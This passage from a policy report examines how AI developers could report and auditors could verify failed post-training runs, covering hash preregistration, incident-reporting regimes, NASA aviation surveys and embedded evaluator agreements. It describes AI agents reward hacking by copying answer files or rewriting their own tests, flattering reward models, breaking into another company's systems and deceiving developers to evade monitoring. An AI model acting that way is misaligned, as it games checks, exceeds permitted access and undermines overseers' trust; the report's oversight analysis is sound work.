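and publish h through a registry or another body that controls the date. After the run, the developer would give the plan and r to an auditor, who would repeat the calculation. If the result matched h, the plan would be the one that existed when the developer published the hash.

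The secret 256-bit random number in the file prevents guessing. If a competitor knew everything else in the plan except which of 20 reward designs, ten learning rates and five target scores the developer had chosen, it could otherwise hash all 1,000 combinations and look for a match. The random number means it would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ numbers for each combination, which no computer could do.

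A matching hash proves only that the plan is at least as old as the hash. The developer could have finished the run the day before making the hash. One of the PhD students in Hullman's trial pointed out that in ordinary preregistration, too, researchers could lie about whether they had already experimented with the data. Hullman concluded that "it's still an honor system."

A developer could publish hashes of ten plans for one run, with target scores from 36% to 45%, and later reveal only the plan that the model satisfied. A registry could prevent this by accepting one hash per run number and requiring the developer to reveal every plan by a deadline, at least to an auditor. The registry would count any unrevealed plan as a missing outcome.

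None of this reveals a run if the developer never published a hash for it. As with a registry, a developer could find a working recipe in secret and preregister only the repeat run. Only the developer's job records would show the earlier runs.

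## Would developers report failed runs in confidence, and to whom?

Developers would probably report some failed runs in confidence, especially to a body that cannot fine them. Even a developer that would never publish its failed runs might do so. But the main current and proposed schemes for reporting AI incidents do not appear to cover runs that failed without endangering anyone. Half a century of confidential reporting in aviation also shows that voluntary reports are good evidence of how things go wrong but poor evidence of how often. To estimate a failure rate, the recipient would need figures on every run or on a random sample of runs.

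### Choosing a recipient

A developer could report to a safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), to a regulator, or to an exchange run by the industry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies how nine US industries handle this choice: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes reporting systems by seven design choices. The last column of the table below adapts this framework to failed training runs, which the paper does not discuss.

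| Design choice | Options in Wei and Heim's framework | What a failure rate would need |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Developers report to a body that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | A new type, for runs that merely failed |
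| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Any failure, with or without risk |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Complete figures from every developer that takes part |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that the recipient can ask questions and remove duplicates |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Published totals and some way of checking them |

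Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine has a good reason not to report. Regulators usually run mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory powers usually run voluntary ones. Companies and employees may trust these agencies more. A regulator may also prefer not to hear about failures that make its own oversight look bad.

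Yet mandatory reporting can bring in far more reports than voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's main database come from manufacturers legally required to submit them. This is a serious argument against relying on voluntary reports for failure statistics.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give governments full reports. These would describe current and upcoming training runs, including the computing, human feedback, training techniques and reward functions involved. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive any.

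This design comes fairly close to providing the data needed to calculate a failure rate. If a government body learned of every run before it started, it would know the total number of runs, and developers would only need to add each run's outcome later. But Kolt and colleagues do not ask for outcomes, and they leave open when and how often developers should report.

Kolt and colleagues' division between readers would also be difficult to apply to reward hacking. They acknowledge that some information, such as a new alignment technique, describes both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. A report that a model learned to exploit a reward for tidy code would warn other developers of a danger, but it would also reveal how the reward worked. For failure rates, the safest solution is to send other developers only the totals.

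Kolt and colleagues suggest removing a developer's name from a report before other developers and experts see it, while letting the government keep the name. They warn that readers may still guess the developer from the tests the report describes. To reassure developers who fear being the only ones to take part, they propose that each pay a deposit and get it back gradually for reporting in good faith.

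Other proposals would have developers report to a neutral third party. Two appear in a compilation by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues. In a 2020 plan, Brundage and colleagues proposed that the third party sign a non-disclosure agreement with each developer, then collect and anonymize reports of its incidents. In a 2023 article, Shrishak proposed that reports of near misses be voluntary, confidential and quick to write, with limited immunity from fines. The reporter would get a receipt before the database's staff removed identifying details, and could show it to a regulator if a serious incident followed.

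Shrishak proposes making reports voluntary because people who take the trouble to report a near miss are doing others a favour. That makes sense for collecting lessons, but a rate calculated from voluntary reports would depend on who chose to report.

### The US government's voluntary practices

The most detailed US guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST develops technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA works to protect civilian computer networks and infrastructure. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The document lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

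The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions without being instructed to, and thereby compromise the rules or security measures that limit their task or keep humans in charge. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An incident can happen during training and need not affect anyone outside the company. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden text, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not count the attack by itself as a control incident.

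Organizations should first meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with the NSA and with CAISSI, the centre at NIST that tests advanced AI, according to an article in the National Law Review. The reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just which system it broke into. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organizations should tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

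Whether reward hacking counts as a control incident depends on how the model does it. Suppose a coding model in training finds a file with the expected answers and copies them. If its instructions said to solve the problems unaided, it has arguably broken a rule that defined its task, and the dispute would be whether the action was "significant". A model that learns to write long, flattering answers because its reward model scores them highly has exploited a bad measure without breaking any rule. The developer might have to discard both models, but only the coding model's run could plausibly count as a control incident.

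Organizations that follow the practices would preserve some of the relevant evidence, since they should keep model weights and intermediate checkpoints to the extent needed to investigate an incident. But they would not have to count their runs, and the risk assessment they should make before starting training can cover several runs.

NIST could extend the guidance. According to MeriTalk, it plans to study what information about AI incidents organizations need to share and report, but has set no deadlines. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. A yearly count of runs started and runs failed would be a small addition to either effort, though neither appears to include one so far.

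### SAFE, an exchange run by industry

In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits another organization's system without authorization;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

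Members would also report certain near misses. Under the timetable in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), they would warn affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days when appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive mentions a 72-hour limit for notifying customers.

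The SAFE Working Group would look for recurring failures and recommend security measures. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), no single company or part of the industry would control its findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

The draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable" would be valuable in any system for reporting failed runs. An operator who thought a real network was a simulation would still have to report an attack on it. A failure log would likewise include a collapse that engineers had expected.

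An Nvidia executive compared the software that connects an agent to its tools with an aircraft's flight recorder, because the software records everything the agent did. Training software keeps a similar record of a run. But the SAFE draft calls for members to preserve such evidence only after an incident.

The draft contains no formal safe harbour, a legal rule limiting how others could use a report against the company that filed it. The draft's backers are relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. An Nvidia security official told Axios there had been very little pushback. Companies may be less willing to share training failures, because an outside attack threatens all of them, while one company's wasted run may benefit its competitors.

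### Legal duties in California and the EU

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents listed in the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary.

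The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices, must report such incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A developer that discards a model before anyone uses it would rarely have caused any of these.

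Even dramatic incidents can fall outside such laws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with the rest of the industry.

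GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, specifying which data developers must keep, and trying out safe harbours to encourage early, frank reports.

There is a strong case for including near misses if the goal is to learn how accidents happen, because harmful events are a small part of what goes wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, a security specialist says that companies never publish cases in which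 an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it.

A near miss, however, is an event that nearly caused an incident. If a model learned to pad its answers and its developer deleted it the next day, that would not count, because nothing dangerous nearly happened. GovAI's proposals would lead to reports of many more training events, but not to a count of failed runs or of runs started.

### Which failures would count

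Three examples show which failures each scheme appears to cover. In the first column, a chatbot learns to flatter its reward model and the developer abandons the run. In the second, a coding agent rewrites the tests that grade it, without leaving its closed training environment. In the third, an agent breaks into another company's computers to look for answers. The entries are interpretations of the schemes' definitions, which officials could read differently.

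| Scheme | Flattering chatbot | Agent that rewrites its tests | Agent that breaks into another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' practices (voluntary) | No | Possibly | Yes |
| SAFE draft (for members) | No | Only if SAFE treats it as a near miss | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | Probably not | Not necessarily, as the Hugging Face case showed |
| EU AI Act | No | Probably not | Depends on the harm |
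| GovAI's recommendations | Probably not | Possibly, as a near miss | Yes |

The flattering chatbot is an ordinary example of reward hacking, but probably none of the schemes would record it. The number of reports under any of them therefore could not be evidence for or against the view that models usually reach a reasonable policy before they start to hack. A low number might leave out many cases like the chatbot, and a high number might consist mostly of security breaches by agents whose training had otherwise worked.

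If developers had to report only "serious" reward hacking, they could find reasons to call most cases minor. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem in US states that exempted thefts of encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. When states closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Asking developers for the outcome of every run would leave them less room to avoid reporting.

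The recipients also differ in what they would publish and how far they would protect a developer:

| | Safety institute | Regulator | Industry exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | CAISSI, under the October 2026 practices | California's Office of Emergency Services | SAFE, under the August 2026 draft |
| Who reads the report | Staff at CAISSI and the NSA | State officials | The exchange's analysts |
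| What becomes public | Details that the organization shares where appropriate | An anonymized annual summary | A factual account when appropriate, and general recommendations |
| What protects the reporter | CAISSI is not a regulator and cannot impose fines | Exemption from public-records requests | Confidentiality, but no formal safe harbour |
| Main weakness for a failure rate | Developers can choose what to send | The law covers only severe incidents | Members would report incidents, not all their runs |

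Of the three, a safety institute seems the best place to send failure statistics. It has staff who understand training, cannot punish the developer, and sells no product of its own. But CAISI may suit American developers better than others. A Chinese company such as Xiaomi is unlikely to send details of its training to a centre that shares this work with the NSA, so calculating an international failure rate would probably require several national institutes or a neutral third party.

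### What NASA's confidential reports can measure

SAFE was inspired by the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report unsafe events and conditions to NASA. Its analysts read each report, may call the reporter for details, and remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they can alert the FAA without revealing who reported it.

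The FAA generally cannot use an ASRS report to punish the person who wrote it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Someone who broke a rule by mistake can also usually avoid a penalty if they have a clean recent record and can show that they filed a report within ten days. NASA runs the system but does not regulate airlines, and Wei and Heim consider its role important in winning people's trust. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

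Even so, NASA warns researchers not to use the reports to infer how common a problem is. People choose whether to file a report, and in many cases nobody has checked their account. NASA says the number of reports of an event gives only a lower limit on how often it happened. If pilots send in 500 reports of a certain mistake, it happened at least about 500 times, allowing for duplicates, but it might have happened 600 or 50,000 times.

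Voluntary reports can even put problems in the wrong order. Suppose developers have 200 runs that crash and 40 that end in reward hacking. Engineers find crashes boring and report only 5% of them, but report half the cases of hacking because those are interesting:

| | Actual cases | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Reward hacking | 40 | 50% | 20 |

Someone who counted the reports would conclude that hacking was twice as common as crashing, when it was a fifth as common. The count could also rise simply because engineers had come to trust the system.

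ASRS reports would still be a good model for learning how runs fail. An engineer could describe the first sign of trouble, the wrong guesses about its cause and the change that fixed it, which a log with fixed fields would mostly omit. Researchers on both sides of the dispute about timing could use such accounts to discover new ways that hacking begins, but not to decide which way is typical.

### Would AI developers use such a system?

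In a 2023 survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues, which Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote, 76% of 51 respondents strongly agreed that laboratories should report accidents and near misses to appropriate government bodies and other laboratories. A further 20% somewhat agreed. But laboratories may not do what experts think they should, and the survey question did not mention failed runs.

Developers' recent record of disclosure is mixed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by agents between July and October 2026. His own tally of lab reports and documented instances is probably over 80. The difference does not prove concealment, because one account may cover several instances, and a security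 vendor has an interest in the problem looking large.

According to the same article, OpenAI notified Australia of one breach 84 days after it happened. Anthropic said that a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police had gone undetected for 72 days. A deadline might shorten the Australian delay, but a duty to report would not have helped in Philadelphia until somebody noticed the tip. OpenAI's public misalignment reports are more systematic, although CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* quotes an analyst who pointed out that the process "remains internal and voluntary".

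A reporting system modelled on ASRS may attract few participants. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, because competition discourages developers from sharing technical information and developers have few labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs.

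Engineers would also lack a pilot's main incentive to report, which is immunity for a rule the pilot may have broken. An engineer whose model collapsed has usually broken no rule, and would take a risk by reporting it, perhaps by violating a confidentiality agreement. Developers would therefore need a different reward, such as access to the shared information, which Kolt and colleagues' rule limits to contributors. A company that reported its failure rate could then learn whether it was doing better or worse than average, which it currently cannot do.

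### The survey that NASA built to estimate rates

NASA knew that ASRS could not show how often things went wrong, so in the late 1990s it began to develop a survey that could. The National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) did not wait for people to come forward. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of pilots and asked how many hours and flights they had flown recently, usually over the past 60 days. They then asked how many times in that period the pilot had experienced particular events, such as a bird strike or a near collision. This gave NASA both parts of a rate:

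rate = events that the sampled pilots reported / hours that the same pilots flew

Between 2001 and 2004, the interviewers spoke to more than 20,000 airline pilots, and a large majority of those they contacted agreed to take part. A pilot who had experienced no problems was as useful as one who had experienced five, because problem rates had to be calculated from all hours flown, including uneventful ones. NASA had planned to interview controllers, mechanics and cabin crew too, but never did.

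The results became the subject of a public dispute in 2007. The Associated Press had requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act, and NASA refused, partly because it said publication could damage airlines' commercial interests and public confidence in them. The AP reported that the pilots had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near mid-air collisions and runway incidents as other government monitoring systems showed. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, told a House committee that the agency should not have given commercial harm as a reason. He also said that NASA had not validated the data and had to protect the pilots' identities. NASA released an edited version of the data on December 31, 2007.

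The survey may have differed from other records because pilots told interviewers about events that never reached the official systems, which is what the survey was supposed to reveal. Or the survey may have overcounted. Two pilots in the same cockpit could both mention the same near collision, so a national estimate might count it twice. Pilots may also have understood a question differently from the officials who define these events.

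The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reviewed NAOMS in 2009. It found the project's overall design appropriate, but concluded that NASA's choices about sampling and other matters made the data hard to analyze. Surveys of this kind could still work, but the dispute shows that the people running one should settle the definitions, the analysis and the rules for publication before they see results that embarrass someone.

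### A survey of training runs

A safety institute could adapt the NAOMS method to post-training. Every two months, it could ask a random sample of engineers how many runs they started in a given period, how many ended without an acceptable model, and why. For runs that ended in reward hacking, it could also ask whether an earlier checkpoint was acceptable. The institute would promise not to show individual answers to anyone, including the engineers' managers.

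The survey would have to avoid NASA's problem of several people reporting the same event. Suppose 20 of 100 runs fail, and each successful run involves three engineers while each failed run involves five, because colleagues come to help. If all the engineers reported every run they had worked on, they would report 20 × 5 = 100 failures and 80 × 3 = 240 successes. The apparent failure rate would be 100/340 = 29% instead of the true 20%. Asking only the person who launched each run would solve this.

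If developers kept complete lists of their runs, the institute could sample runs instead of people. For a true failure rate of about 20%, the number of randomly chosen runs that would give a margin of error of five percentage points is roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246

A sample of 246 runs is small enough for engineers to describe each run properly. Unlike pilots, they would not have to rely on memory, since the training software records most of the details. But if engineers answered for only 200 of the 246 runs and reported 40 failures, the failure rate in the sample could be anywhere from 40/246 = 16% to 86/246 = 35%, depending on how many of the other 46 runs failed. A high response rate would matter more than a large sample, especially if engineers were reluctant to discuss their worst runs.

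A survey would need the developers' permission, because engineers cannot normally discuss unreleased models with outsiders. Management could then interfere, for example by choosing which teams the institute may contact or by leaving runs off the list. The institute could separately ask the company for official totals and its engineers for confidential answers. If a company reported that 5% of its runs had failed but its engineers' answers implied 30%, the institute could start by asking about the discrepancy, even before anyone opened the job records.

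## Can an auditor check a developer's run history?

An auditor who can see a developer's job records, computing bills and saved checkpoints can check most of its run history. The auditor would have to confirm that the list of runs is complete and gives the correct outcome for each run. Nobody appears to have done this for post-training runs. Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are studying whether models are dangerous, and none of their published terms explicitly gives them access to abandoned runs.

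The method below borrows from financial auditing, in which accountants compare a company's list of debts with records that other people keep, such as bank statements, and examine a sample of the entries closely. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposes a similar approach to safety in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A developer makes a specific claim, and outsiders try to verify or falsify it. For failed runs, the claim might be "We started 400 post-training runs last year, and 100 of them ended without an acceptable model."

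### Finding runs that are missing from the list

Computing clusters use a job scheduler, software that decides which job gets which processors and when. Its records normally show when each job started and ended, how many processors it used and who launched it. The auditor would add up the processor-hours and subtract those used by the listed runs.

Suppose the developer's post-training cluster used 1,000,000 processor-hours and the listed runs account for 920,000. The remaining 80,000 hours could include 80 unlisted runs of 1,000 hours each. If the developer lists 400 runs with 100 failures, and all 80 unlisted runs failed, the true failure rate is 180/480 = 37.5% instead of 25%.

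The gap may have an innocent explanation, because developers also use processors to test models, generate training data and track down bugs. The auditor would look up the jobs behind the unexplained hours and check whether each one changed a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A job that saved a series of new checkpoints was probably a training run. If the auditor could attribute 70,000 of the 80,000 hours to other work, the remaining 10,000 would be enough for only ten hidden runs of 1,000 hours, but still enough for 100 runs of 100 hours.

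Leaving pretraining out of the comparison would help. If a developer used 100 million processor-hours on all its work, including pretraining, a 1% error in its records would amount to a million hours, enough for 1,000 post-training runs.

A dishonest developer could close the gap by overstating the length of every listed run by about 9%. An auditor would catch this by comparing each listed length with the scheduler's record of that run. The developer could also delete jobs from the scheduler's records, so the total should come from someone else, such as the cloud company that bills it. For a developer with its own data center, electricity use gives a rough check. None of these checks would reveal a run on computers that the auditor doesn't know about, so the auditor would also need to see what the developer pays for computing elsewhere.

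Sampling provides a separate test. The auditor picks jobs at random from the scheduler's records of training and looks for each one in the developer's list. It would be useless to start from the list, because a hidden run isn't on it. If 60 sampled jobs all appear in the list, the largest share u of unlisted jobs that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − u)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so u ≈ 4.9%

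If 5% of the jobs were unlisted, a sample of 60 would miss all of them less than one time in 20. That may not be reassuring enough, because on a cluster that ran 10,000 training jobs, nearly 500 could still be unlisted. To lower the upper limit on the unlisted share to 1%, an auditor would have to check about 300 jobs and find none unlisted. If one of the original 60 were unlisted, the limit would rise to 7.7%.

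If the auditor picks jobs with equal probability, a ten-minute test is as likely to be checked as a month of training. The auditor could instead make each job's chance of selection proportional to its processor-hours. Sixty clean results would then mean that unlisted jobs accounted for at most about 5% of the computing, however many there were. This version better suits an auditor who is mainly worried about large hidden failures.

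Whichever method the auditor uses, the developer must finalize its list of runs before learning which jobs are in the sample. Otherwise, it could add any sampled runs it had left out. To prove the list hasn't changed, the developer could publish a hash of it first, as in the scheme for preregistered plans. The auditor would also need the registry's rules on size thresholds, restarts and branches to match jobs to runs.

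### Checking the outcomes

A complete list can still mislead if the developer has labeled failures as successes. To check for this, the auditor would take a random sample of runs and classify them again without seeing the developer's labels. Two people would independently classify each run, using its settings, training curves, test scores and saved checkpoints. Someone else would first remove the run's name and anything that shows what became of the model, because people who know that a run led to a famous product will probably judge it more leniently.

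Imagine that the developer reports 300 successes and 100 failures. The auditor samples 50 of each and decides that five of the successes were really failures and one of the failures was really a success. Applying those error rates to the whole list gives

300 × 5/50 + 100 × 49/50 = 30 + 98 = 128 failures

The corrected failure rate is 128/400 = 32%, compared with the reported 25%. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on finding only five mislabeled runs in a sample of 50 reported successes. The true share of mislabeled successes could plausibly be from 3% to 22%, which would put the failure rate between 27% and 41% even if the estimate for the reported failures were exactly right. Since most of the uncertainty comes from the reported successes, the auditor should spend most of the remaining time checking those.

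If the developer's log marks a hacked run's earlier checkpoints "not tested", an auditor could also test them to provide evidence on the dispute over timing.

The developer must still have the checkpoints. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so 40 runs with 20 checkpoints each would fill 1,600 terabytes. A developer has little reason to keep so many copies of models it has rejected. Developers could keep every checkpoint for, say, 30 days after a run ends. The auditor would pick a few runs during that time, and the developer could then delete the rest.

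Branches can hide failures in a subtler way. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) says that when reward hacking gets bad enough to hold back a model's abilities, a developer may fix the faulty grader, return to a checkpoint from before the trouble began and start a new branch there. If that branch succeeds, the developer may remember the whole process as one good run. The auditor could find the abandoned part by checking which checkpoint each run started from and what else was trained from it.

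Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine post-training by testing intermediate checkpoints, inspecting the training data, and reviewing the developer's decisions. For the last of these, which it calls a process review, the developer records what it saw at each branch point and how it responded. Such a record would be very useful for classifying outcomes. But the proposal covers the training that leads up to a release, so it would not include a project that never produced a releasable model.

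The amount of material may be a bigger obstacle than the statistics. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face had six days on site. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An auditor coding a sample of 100 runs could have people read the evidence, at least for the doubtful cases, but could not do so for thousands of runs.

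### The terms of METR's pilot

METR, the evaluator that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It did not count failed training runs, but it shows what terms four competing developers were willing to accept.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions, including how it monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose in a joint public report.

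METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the limits of this arrangement. No company had the right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, though companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But any company could have left the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

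METR also described how its need for good working relationships affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

These terms would be much more damaging to a failure rate than to a description of risks. Suppose four companies have the same number of runs and failure rates of 10%, 15%, 20% and 55%. If the last one withdrew silently, the average would fall from 25% to 15%, and readers would not know that any data was missing. Auditors of run histories would at least have to name any company that withdrew.

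### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give them "employee-like access." In principle, this access could be enough to audit run histories, since engineers who train models can usually see what else is running on the cluster.

*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question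 those redactions without revealing what they cover.

It's unclear whether METR could see Anthropic's abandoned runs under these terms. The risk assessment teams themselves may not use the scheduler's records, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. METR would also have to decide that counting failed runs was worth its time. Its published work so far concerns misalignment, monitoring and the automation of AI research.

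OpenAI announced narrower arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations:

- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run.
- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will study, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' controls, and will see selected checkpoints and records of how OpenAI intervened in training.
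- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behavior. It will see a few models and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

METR will produce detailed evidence about one run, which OpenAI and METR chose for its size. That evidence won't show how often other runs fail. Goodfire may well see more failures as they happen than the other firms do, but according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

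Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This restriction would prevent Transluce from publishing an audit of failed runs, because almost every model from an abandoned run is used only internally. Transluce could give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a committee member might learn the failure rate while the public did not.

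Apollo Research has a different difficulty with what employees say. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the team had scrapped 20 runs before the one under review, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or records of those runs to publish the number. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could still report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

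Several researchers have complained that OpenAI's program falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Engineers often discuss a failing run there long before anyone writes a report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI declined.

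Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluators' access to a model from the information and time they get. Most current agreements give evaluators relatively generous access to models. An auditor of run histories would hardly need to use the models, except to test checkpoints, but would need a lot of information about runs that nobody has selected in advance. A request for the scheduler's records would therefore be a good test of these agreements.

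### The Illinois law and the White House accord

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor will check whether the developer is complying with the law and assess its internal controls.

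Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that the developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. Whether that includes abandoned runs depends on what the auditor is checking. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the audit checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its AI framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks. If a framework promised that the developer would investigate every training run in which a model evaded its monitors, the auditor would have good reason to ask for those runs, but a run that produced gibberish would probably be irrelevant.

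The law will give auditors legal access to developers' internal records, so they could check the number of runs started and failed if Illinois later required developers to report it. Developers must also keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, according to DLA Piper (2026).

In September 2026, leading AI developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes this commitment as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls, and presents its embedded assessments as part of meeting it. Neither description of the commitment includes a right to see a complete list of runs.

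| Arrangement | Would an outsider see abandoned runs? |
|---|---|
| METR's early 2026 pilot | It did not study them |
| METR at Anthropic | Possibly, but the published terms don't mention them |
| METR at OpenAI | No, the first phase covers one selected run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Perhaps some abandoned branches, through records of interventions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Perhaps in old transcripts, but it could not publish results about internal-only models |
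| Goodfire at OpenAI | Perhaps while monitoring training, mainly for OpenAI's benefit |
| Illinois audit law | Only if the auditor needs them to check compliance |
| White House accord | No stated right |

### Technical proofs of what happened in training

Computer scientists have looked for ways to prove a training history without relying on the developer's word. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues had the developer save checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the settings and the order in which the model saw its data. A verifier picks some intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly, because processors round numbers in slightly different ways, so the verifier accepts the interval if

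distance between repeated and saved weights < δ

where δ is a small tolerance. If a run has 20 intervals and the verifier repeats two of them, the check costs about a tenth as much computing as the run, plus the storage.

Other researchers later exploited this tolerance to construct false histories that passed the check and took less computing than real training. Reinforcement learning would also be harder to repeat than the ordinary training in the original experiments, because the model's own randomly sampled answers become its training data. The developer would have to save those answers, and the verifier would have to check that the model could plausibly have produced them.

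Even a flawless proof of this kind would cover only the run the developer chose to prove, so an auditor would learn nothing from it about other runs.

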